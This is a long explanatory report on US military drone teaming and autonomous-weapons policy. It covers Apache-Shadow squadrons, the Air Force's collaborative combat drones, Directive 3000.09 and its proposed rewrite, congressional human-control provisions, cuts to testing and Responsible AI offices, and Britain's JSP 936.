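Ball credits the results to flexibility. His soldiers chose aircraft to suit each mission and modified the drones as they went. For instance, they hastily fitted some with radio relays to reach places that ground towers couldn't. He took these lessons to the Army's leaders, who he says had "vested interests in maintaining the status quo" and kept drones in a supporting role.

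### How much of the drone a pilot controls

Soldiers at a ground station normally fly the drone, but an Apache crew can ask them to share control. The Army divides this shared control into levels.

| Level | What the Apache crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly |
| 2 | Watch its video directly |
| 3 | Also point its camera and other sensors |
| 4 | Also direct its flight path |
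| 5 | Also launch and land it |

Levels 2 to 4 follow the definitions that Apache pilots gave in the U.S. Army's *Aviation Digest* (2014). Vergun (2015), in *First unit fields Apache-Shadow combo*, instead describes level 3 as the ability to fire the drone's missile. He quotes a battalion commander who said that pilots rarely keep control for long because the ground operators fly so well. In practice, pilots mostly relied on a video feed and radio calls.

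In May 2014, an Apache battalion in Afghanistan tried to team up with the Gray Eagle, a large armed drone. The pilots had trained for more than a year at home, but no Gray Eagle with the right data link was based near them. The drone's operators had never learned to connect with an Apache, and they used a different format for requesting attacks. The crews worked together and solved both problems within a week, then fired a missile at a practice target that the drone had marked with a laser.

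They couldn't solve the third problem themselves. Under the Gray Eagle's airworthiness release, the Army's formal permission to fly it, Apache crews in flight could only receive the drone's video, except at a training centre in California. Although the equipment was ready, the crews had to practise controlling the drone's sensors on the ground until the Army lifted the restriction that summer.

Nobody was clearly responsible for bringing the crews together, either. Captain Jeff Meinders, an instructor at a training centre in Germany, wrote in the same U.S. Army digest that planners usually brought in the drone crews last. Instructors had to keep asking whether anyone had told the drone crews when to come to the briefing.

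### One commander for both aircraft

The Army responded by putting Apaches and drones in the same unit. Until then, a drone platoon might share a base with Apache pilots but report to a different commander, whose orders didn't always allow the two to work together. In March 2015, after a trial in May 2014, an Apache battalion at Fort Bliss, Texas, became the first squadron to have both. Nine more Apache units were to convert over the next four and a half years, according to DVIDS's *1AD CAB conducts first teamed Apache, drone exercise*.

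The Army was also retiring the Kiowa Warrior, the small helicopter that had scouted for the Apaches. It chose to replace it with the Shadow, an unarmed drone that infantry brigades already used for reconnaissance. The Shadow would scout ahead and mark targets with a laser while the Apaches stayed behind cover.

After the first squadron returned from Iraq in 2016, Lieutenant Colonel Tory Burgess, who managed the Shadow programme, said the drones had "performed very well" (Government Executive, *Drone-Helicopter Teams Performing ‘Very Well’ Against ISIS*, 2016). But his office had only just started interviewing the squadron and had an obvious interest in a favourable answer. He also said that only two of the four aircraft in a platoon carried laser designators, so the other two could not mark targets for an Apache.

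### Why units left the Shadow behind

Some squadrons later deployed to the Middle East without their Shadows. One company commander told Steckler that his unit already had more reliable and more lethal reconnaissance aircraft there.

Part of the trouble was launching the Shadow. Apache crews could take off at a moment's notice, while the drone had a slow launch sequence and needed a sturdy runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. It also couldn't fly in winds that Apaches routinely handled. Burgess had acknowledged a similar gap in 2016, saying the Army wanted the Shadow to handle two inches of rain an hour so it could keep up with the helicopters. An Apache crew therefore has to either delay its launch to wait for the drone or leave without it and be unable to use the link.

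When both aircraft were flying, the Apache crew could still be too busy. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), examined an improved Shadow in late 2020. Its report, *RQ-7Bv2 Block III SHADOW*, found that teaming added little work for the drone's operators but too much for Apache crews in some conditions, where they rated it "not possible". According to Steckler, a badly placed antenna also made the connection unreliable, so crews who were already too busy had to troubleshoot it.

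The Army moved the Shadow from infantry to aviation units to put the drone and Apache crews under one commander, but the aviation units wanted it less. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator who went through the change, told Steckler that infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset" and aviation units thought it "just a liability". Both views make sense, because an infantry brigade with few aircraft benefits from even a slow drone, while an Apache squadron already has good sensors and can fly them to the target.

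The Apache and Shadow crews were also unequal. Officers and warrant officers who had been through flight school flew the Apaches, while enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay flew the Shadows. The warrant officers who led the Shadow crews were not required to have operated a drone. The Army trained the drone crews in Arizona and the helicopter crews in Alabama. It also investigated a crashed Shadow almost as thoroughly as a crashed helicopter, which discouraged units from testing the drone's limits.

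The tactics changed little. DOT&E said the Army had not updated them for the improved Shadow, so the test unit flew it the same way as the old one. More than five years after the first joint squadron formed, the office recommended adding teaming to the Shadow crews' training manual.

### How bad news travelled

Steckler says this lasted so long because units had no good way to report failure. When mid-level officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort, so units learned to report progress. Steckler's own squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in an exercise arranged around the drone's limits. The Army named the squadron its top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for this work.

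Much of this account therefore comes from one former officer, who served in these squadrons and chose whom to interview. Other sources support a good deal of it. DOT&E confirms the workload and the neglected tactics, and adds that the test unit had to replace six engines. Burgess confirms the problem with rain, and the Army pilots and instructors writing in 2014 described poor joint training and planning. The claim that commanders suppressed bad news rests mainly on Steckler. It would explain why the Army's own reports were so favourable, but it is hard to test, because anyone who accepts it has reason to discount a favourable report from a unit.

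DOT&E's findings, which come from outside the Army, do not entirely support Steckler. He writes that it soon became clear that teaming would not make the force more effective, but DOT&E concluded that it made Apache crews more lethal and more likely to survive. Both may be right, because the evaluators measured what a crew gained once the drone was airborne and connected, whereas much of Steckler's complaint is that this happened too rarely to justify the effort.

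The Army phased out the Shadow drone in 2024, calling it "not capable" on a modern battlefield (AviationPros, *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones to Fill Void*, 2024). At the end of that year, it expected to issue a replacement in fiscal year 2025, but by August 2025 the date had slipped to 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Amid shakeup, Army plans to replace Gray Eagle and Shadow drones*, 2025). In May 2025, the Army also announced plans to inactivate 11 active air cavalry squadrons (Breaking Defense, 2025).

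Teaming continued without the Shadow. Apache pilots from Fort Carson, Colorado, worked with Gray Eagles in the Middle East in 2023, and the drones sent them information 20 to 30 minutes before the helicopters reached an objective. One pilot flew while the other handled the drone, which made the workload manageable. But Apaches far outnumber Gray Eagles, so the Army had too few drones for its crews to practise with. An instructor complained that new pilots read about teaming in handouts and "never actually get to do it".

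### The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters, carry extra missiles and extend the fighters' sensor range. Their main job at first will be air-to-air combat. General Atomics makes one model, the FQ-42, and Anduril makes the other, the FQ-44. (The prototypes have a Y in front of the name.)

On paper, the human and the software have fairly clear roles. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials promise that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon and will keep command of the aircraft at all times. Once the operator gives the order, the software can carry out the firing sequence within limits the pilot has set. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, which fits the Pentagon's definition as long as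 a person also selects each target.

In a test reported on 15 July 2026, a YFQ-44A drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's software received a target's track. An operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, according to the company's account in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), and the target existed only as data. The test therefore checked the steps from a human order to a missile launch, but not whether the missile would hit a target. Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar drones at real target aircraft in December 2025.

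Neither the Air Force nor Anduril said whether the operator was in a cockpit or on the ground. The difference matters because the Air Force expects F-22 pilots to be the first to control CCAs in flight, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Because an F-22 has only one seat, its pilot can't split the work with a second crew member as Apache crews can. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* reports that in October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, a stand-in for the new drones, in a company-funded demonstration. An F-22 pilot has also controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit, according to TWZ. These flights show that the connection works, but not whether a pilot can manage it under fire, which is harder and is the kind of problem the Apache crews had.

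The promise that a human will keep command "at all times" also depends on the link between operator and drone. If jamming cuts the link before the operator orders a shot, the drone is not allowed to fire under the Air Force's rule. It would then need instructions, chosen beforehand, for what to do without a link.

### Learning before the squadrons form

The Air Force gave much of this work to an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, set up so that airmen could develop tactics for the drones, and work out how to organise and support them, before operational squadrons receive them. How many drones a pilot can direct, for example, depends on how much attention each one needs, as the operator-span formula shows. That attention is best measured with pilots who are busy flying. The Army largely left such questions to its first Apache–Shadow squadron, which worked out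 its tactics while preparing to go to war.

The Air Force also buys the drones' mission software separately from the aircraft, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. If operators are unhappy, the supplier loses income, a penalty that a frustrated Shadow platoon could not impose. However, the arrangement covers only the software, and it works only if operators feel free to complain.

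The Air Force is buying the aircraft before choosing their main software. It awarded production contracts for both models in June 2026, four months early, and plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Three companies are still competing to supply the software, and the Air Force intends to choose one by summer 2027. A common, government-owned design standard should let it move software between aircraft. But pilots who train with one company's product may have to relearn some of their work if another company wins.

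Steckler expects CCAs to be easier to absorb than swarms of cheap drones because they largely extend the existing way of fighting, with small numbers of drones flying alongside crewed fighters. That is plausible, but he faults the Army for treating drones as accessories to helicopters, and the Air Force's plan also keeps the crewed aircraft at the centre. The organisation has to change less under such a plan, so it can probably be ready sooner, though it may also gain less from the drones. The Air Force has one clear advantage over the Army because manufacturers designed its drones to accompany fighters, whereas the Shadow was an old reconnaissance drone that the Army put to a new use.

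### The Fire Scout's long wait after its first flight

A production contract and a successful test do not show when troops will be able to use an aircraft. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, also progressed quickly at first.

| Step | MQ-8C Fire Scout | Anduril's CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Development or prototype contract | 2012 | April 2024 |
| First flight | 2013 | October 2025 |
| Production contract | | June 2026 |
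| Cleared for operations, or first fielded | 2019 | Planned before the end of the decade |
| Decision to retire | 2024 | |

The dates for Anduril's aircraft up to the production contract come from Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Chooses Anduril FQ-44 to Scale Future Combat Aviation*, and the Fire Scout dates come from Steckler.

Engineers took about a year to get the Fire Scout into the air. Steckler doesn't say how much of the next six years went to development and how much to assessment. Testing can't account for all of that time, because it delays a weapon only when a finished design is waiting for the results, and engineers were still changing the Fire Scout.

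The dates show less clearly whether the Navy's needs changed. The Navy bought the Fire Scout helicopter after an urgent request from the field in 2011, and cleared it eight years after that request. Nothing in Steckler's account suggests that changing needs delayed the clearance. The Navy then fielded the helicopter only in small numbers, spent several years upgrading it and grounded the fleet for months after a series of accidents in 2020. Five years after clearing the helicopter, the Navy decided to retire it. Steckler doesn't give the Navy's reasons, and the accidents may have mattered as much as any change in what the Navy wanted.

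If Anduril's drone also needed six years after its first flight, it would be ready in October 2031, well after the Air Force's target. The two aircraft are too different to forecast one from the other, and the Air Force is ordering aircraft while it tests them. Ordering early brings deliveries forward but doesn't speed up testing, training or the development of tactics, so the first drones could arrive before their pilots are ready to command them.

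## The Pentagon's approval rule for autonomous weapons

The Air Force's new drones can join squadrons without the senior review that the Pentagon requires for many autonomous weapons, as long as a person selects every target. Directive 3000.09 sets out that review. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), when she held the same post.

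The directive lists what a military service has to show, and which officials it has to convince, before troops receive a weapon. Several news reports have mistaken it for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, but the Congressional Research Service points out that American policy contains no such ban. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than law, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

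### What "appropriate" leaves open

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot.

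Other parts of the directive give some content to its requirement for human judgement, which almost any weapon would otherwise seem to meet. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Trained operators must have a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators know the weapon and its tactics well enough to use judgement.

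The Department of Defense also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly says this does not mean minimising risk by never firing. It gives no number for "acceptable", so a senior official has to decide what level is acceptable.

### Two reviews, four officials

A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to developing the full system. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build and fly early prototypes of a weapon before it needs senior approval.

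The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military, must approve the weapon at both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
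| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Unintended attacks | The design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
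| Correcting software | | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

Reviewers mostly judge plans in the first review and require evidence in the second. The second review also makes organisational readiness a formal condition of fielding, so a service with an excellent drone but no doctrine for using it should fail that review.

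A working group supports the officials. It includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and members of the Joint Staff. A service can ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review and what objections to expect. The directive sets no deadline for the officials' answer.

A service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because fielding includes any operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon. Tests and exercises don't need that approval, so troops can legitimately use them to learn about a weapon early.

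### Which weapons skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior-level review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they fire only at equipment, not people, and are used to protect drones on operations or to defend bases, crewed vehicles or crewed ships against attacks that could overwhelm them by speed or number. The exemption also covers jammers and similar devices that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. All of these weapons still need legal review, testing and ordinary approval.

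Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, since it defends bases against missiles while an operator watches. The exemption makes sense during a barrage, but it also means that the senior officials may never review a weapon with Patriot's record of friendly fire.

The exemption depends on use as well as design. Suppose a base has a gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones. If the commander of American forces in the region wants to move the gun forward to hunt drones over enemy territory, the commander needs specific approval, because the gun would no longer be defending the base.

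The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or software that is not part of a weapon. CSIS would bring targeting software under the directive by counting it as a weapon.

### One drone's path through the process

A hypothetical Army drone, the Plover, carries a warhead and crashes into enemy rocket launchers. In the first version, an operator picks out a launcher on video and the drone guides itself to it. This version is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review.

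Then jamming starts to cut the video before the operator can choose a target. The Army asks for a second mode, in which the Plover searches a set area for 20 minutes and attacks any launcher of a particular model. A model is a class of targets rather than a specific group, so the Plover is autonomous in this mode. It now needs senior review, even if crews expect to use the old mode most days.

The Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The officials ask what the drone does when it reaches the edge of its area or its twenty-minute limit, and what stops it from attacking a civilian lorry loaded with long pipes, which resembles a launcher from above. They approve development after satisfying themselves about the design, the test plans and the preliminary legal review.

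Testers later find that the software mistakes 1 in 100 such lorries for a launcher. In an empty desert, where the drone might see three on a flight, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Along a busy road where it sees 70, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 per cent. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent and that the drone doesn't find a real launcher first. The officials approve the Plover for deserts.

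A year later the Army wants to use the Plover near towns. Its hardware and software are unchanged, but it needs a new senior review because the environment is very different and the risk might be more than ten times as high. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, types of target or expected enemy countermeasures would also require a review, if the change fell outside what the officials had approved. A small software repair wouldn't, although the Army would still have to test it. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a change needs a new review depends largely on how broadly the officials wrote the first approval.

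If a war begins before the second review is complete, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review because of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver lifts only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, legal review, doctrine and training, which are in other parts of the directive, still apply.

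A waiver might save little time. In the hypothetical 20-month programme described earlier, it would remove only the two months of final approval. Troops could have the weapon after 10 months, when testing ends, only if the Army also sent it out without doctrine or training. The waiver doesn't permit that, but it does remove the review in which senior officials are supposed to catch such omissions.

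### Whether the review has delayed anything

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, American officials said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. Evidence since then is scarce. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that a new programme to field large numbers of cheap drones might hasten decisions about lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons or was developing them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* said in June that the department had shared little about how it applies the directive.

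Members of Congress may know more. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence secretary to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Another, for fiscal year 2026, requires notice of any waiver.

If no weapon went through the review before 2019, none was delayed waiting for a signature, but the review could still have had an effect. A programme manager who expects difficulty getting approval from three very senior officials may design a semi-autonomous weapon instead. The military would then get autonomy later, or never, and no record would show a delay. Anduril's Altius can reportedly work alone, but the company says a person approves each target. Anduril may have kept a person in that role to avoid the review, but it may also think its customers prefer human approval, or not yet trust its software to choose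 targets.

No one has shown that the senior review caused any of the delays described in earlier sections. The Shadow was unarmed, and Patriot and Aegis had been in service for decades before the directive existed. The Gray Eagle's restriction came from an airworthiness release, which is a separate permission. To show that the directive hindered development, someone would need evidence from inside a programme, such as a design that engineers changed to avoid the review.

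Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office receives the requests for review, believes that a clear procedure helps programmes go ahead. The reasoning is that managers won't propose an autonomous weapon if they wrongly believe such weapons are banned, but they can work through a checklist. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, he told reporters that one aim was to create a common understanding of what it meant, and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also stressed that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

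Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objects to the directive's loopholes. The directive sets no criteria for granting a waiver and no minimum level of human judgement. It also binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover an armed drone that belongs to the CIA.

Horowitz and Human Rights Watch both see the directive as a way of approving autonomous weapons, which he considers its strength and the campaigners consider its weakness. In practice, they disagree about whether officials would ever refuse a bad weapon that a service strongly wanted. Outsiders can't settle that while the Pentagon publishes so little. If Horowitz is right about confusion, rewriting the directive too often could slow fielding, because managers could misunderstand each new version.

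### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. It also barred AI suppliers from keeping the power to disable systems that troops depend on.

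The White House ordered the national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI was reliable and controllable. Controllable meant that people could monitor a system and correct it. The updated directive also had to respect the chain of command. The order did not specify whether the senior review was an unnecessary barrier or part of keeping AI controllable.

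The same memorandum set its deadlines in an odd order. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, but the Pentagon had to finish its weapons rule by 3 September, a month before those methods were due. A good rule would depend on them. The Pentagon could have written the rule so that the methods could be added later, but a requirement to pass tests is hard to judge before the tests are defined.

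Critics of the 2023 directive disagree about how much needs changing. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI, including tests that their algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly, but it leaves the detailed methods to other offices. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore right only in a narrow sense when it reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI.

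A week after the order, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how a revised directive would prevent attacks on American troops and civilians in allied countries, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

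Gallego's most interesting argument concerned bases. The United States fights far from home, so it depends on other governments for airfields and permission to fly over their territory. If an American weapon kills a host country's civilians, that government might withdraw its permission. An enemy could try to bring this about by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. A weapon that can be tricked this way could do more damage to American power than to the enemy, even if accidents are rare, because the enemy would choose when they happen.

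The argument supports testing weapons against deliberate deception, and the 2023 directive already requires tests against adaptive enemies. It less clearly supports keeping the requirement for three senior signatures, unless the services would not test properly without it. They may not, because a service that wants a weapon soon has more reason than outside officials to be satisfied with its own testing.

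The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have acted without announcing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and the law gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify Congress of any change to the directive, so lawmakers could learn of a new version before the public does.

In late November, Pentagon officials set October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A manager who starts developing an autonomous weapon for the command now cannot know which checklist will apply when development ends. Some managers will wait for the new rule, and others may hurry to get approval under the old one.

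### The Senate's attempt to put human control into law

In June 2026, the Senate's defence committee approved its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. The bill would require people to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene. It would require fail-safes, records of what the weapons did and reports of incidents. It also proposed a new command for autonomous warfare.

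Senator Mark Kelly, another Arizona Democrat, added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). By then, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

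Some of the bill's requirements resemble the directive's. The directive already requires clear controls and a way for operators to deactivate functions, and weapons must stop or request operator input if they can't stay within their limits. The main difference is that only Congress can repeal a law, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite the directive and a deputy secretary can waive its senior review.

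Records and incident reports could add the most, because they would help answer questions that nobody outside the Pentagon can answer now. Much of what outsiders know about Patriot's faults comes from investigations after people died. A requirement to report near misses could reveal a pattern before anybody died, if units reported them honestly. They might not, since the Apache squadrons learned to report only progress.

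A duty to allow intervention raises a harder problem, because it could mean two things. If a person must be able to stop the weapon at every moment, a jammed drone has to break off its attack as soon as it loses contact, which would rule out the Plover's second mode entirely. If a fail-safe that the commander set before launch is enough, the drone may carry on within its limits, and the second mode would be legal with a timer and a boundary. The law's exact wording would therefore matter much more than its general commitment to human control.

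The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, released what they called negotiated text. They did not say in their announcement what had become of the human-control provisions. The House released a version the same day, and the two chambers still had differences to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*. The provisions approved in committee in June may not reach the final law, and none will bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

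### Who is left to do the reviewing

The senior officials can't test a drone themselves. They depend on offices below them, and two of the most important have become weaker.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, and decides what further tests a weapon needs after its software changes. This is the office that found that Apache crews had too much to do. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the cut removed redundant work, and the services do run many tests of their own.

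If the office has to drop something, checks on weapons already in service would be an obvious choice, because no fielding date depends on them. The Plover's second year would then be riskier than its first, because new software would arrive, the enemy would learn to build decoys, and fewer people would be checking whether the original test results still held. The cut could speed up fielding a little but weaken the control that is supposed to continue afterwards.

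The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains sections on the office's deputy directors and on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes.

The other weakened office is in charge of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon adopted an implementation plan in 2022 with 64 lines of effort, covering tools, processes and staff. The chief digital and AI officer leads the work, and the military services and other parts of the department do much of it.

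Both senior reviews of a weapon include a check against that plan, and a service cannot easily show that its drone follows the plan if the tools for doing so don't exist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the office's ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that nearly half of the plan is unfinished, which would be roughly 30 of the 64 efforts.

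The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), four parts of the department told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from others' practices while it built its own oversight system.

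GAO recommended that the AI office address its staff shortage and define the council's roles and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. Neither is expensive for a department that is spending heavily to give troops AI. The office needs seven more people to fill its authorised posts.

The audit shows that one of the checks in the senior review depends on unfinished work. It doesn't show that any weapon is late or that any unsafe weapon passed the review. The audit covers military AI in general, and many of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026 have nothing to do with weapons.

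Until August 2025, the chief of the AI office reported to the deputy secretary, who decides on waivers. The chief now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who approves weapons at the first review and whose main job is to develop new technology. The AI office still has its own seat on the working group, but its representative may find it harder to object to something the under secretary wants.

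The meaning of "responsible" is also shifting. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to build trust and so speed up adoption. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 added that Responsible AI should use models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. A reviewer cannot learn from a supplier's permission whether a drone can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. The 2022 focus on trust seems more useful for fielding weapons, since the Navy captain who put off an AI update had permission to use it but lacked confidence in it.

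### Proposals for changing the rule

The case for faster approval is strongest where the threat changes quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against "a fast-moving threat". Troops can die while officials deliberate over a weapon that might have saved them, and the weapon's safety review doesn't include those deaths.

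However, counter-drone weapons are a weak argument against the senior review in particular. Many of them defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they are already exempt from it. Their delays come from purchasing and other approvals. An attack drone like the Plover is a better example. Suppose its software needs a substantial change every six months to keep up with enemy decoys, and each change requires two six-week reviews. Approval would take 12 of every 26 weeks, giving the opponent an advantage for nearly half the year.

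The officials could avoid this by approving a wider range of changes in advance. They might let the Army retrain the Plover's software as often as it liked, so long as the drone stayed in deserts, attacked only launchers and passed a fixed set of tests each time. That would be much faster, and senior officials would only have to review changes that really alter the risk. But it would require good tests and enough testers to run them, so cutting the testing staff makes this kind of approval harder to do well.

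Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a legal minimum of human involvement. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for robust guardrails in the defence bill. Their case grew stronger in 2026, when the president ordered the main rule on autonomous weapons rewritten in 90 days. A rule that can change so quickly offers little assurance to allies or to soldiers who have to work beside the weapons.

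The minimum human role is hard to set. A law that only requires a person to authorise force before launch would change little, because nearly every weapon would pass. Requiring a person to approve each target would make Patriot's automatic mode illegal during the missile barrages it exists for. Congress could exempt missile defence, as the directive does, and apply a stricter minimum to weapons that search for targets. This seems the most promising version, though it would still prevent some attacks under jamming, and supporters should admit that. A person who approves each target can also still decide badly, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

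Brennan Deveraux, a US Army strategist, proposes employment principles that would guide commanders in deciding whether to use a weapon on a particular day. These would address a gap left by the senior review, which governs whether the military may have the weapon. Officials in Washington approved the Plover for deserts, but only the commander on the spot can find out that a refugee convoy is crossing this particular desert.

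Principles are also quicker to write than doctrine and easier to revise after a mistake. But they work only if commanders understand the weapon well enough to apply them, and a commander under pressure can interpret a principle loosely. Principles would do little to stop the Pentagon from fielding a drone with bad software, since a commander cannot discover a one-in-a-hundred error during a battle. Testers have to find that error beforehand and tell the commander about it.

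## British rules and the UN talks on human control

Britain's main rule, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is usually known as JSP 936, for Joint Service Publication. It covers AI used for any purpose, from guiding missiles to sorting job applications, whereas the American directive covers weapons. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, but as of early December 2026 the November 2024 text appears to be the latest public version.

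Under the American directive, a program that spots enemy vehicles and recommends which to hit needs no weapons review if it isn't part of a weapon. In Britain, JSP 936 requires the same program to have a risk assessment, testing and someone responsible for it, even if a soldier makes every decision to fire. However, an older automatic gun with no AI could count as autonomous in the United States but fall outside JSP 936.

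### What counts as human control

JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". A person doesn't necessarily have to approve each attack. People can also keep control by limiting where and for how long a system operates and what it may do. The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system acts rather than what it does.

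*Killing By Code*, a briefing by Drone Wars UK, a group critical of military drones, calls the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The policy is vague as a standard, because nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether the Plover, the hypothetical drone that hunts rocket launchers by itself, would meet it.

But the directive also requires each project team to record where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable, for every setting in which troops will use the system. For the Plover, the Army would have to write that a commander chooses the patch of desert and the 20-minute limit, and that nobody can intervene once the enemy jams the link. A reviewer can challenge a statement like that, and so can the public if the ministry publishes it.

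### Who owns the risk, and who approves it

Each major organisation in the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper checks. All of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Their executive boards must also send a yearly statement to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, and back it with evidence that auditors can check.

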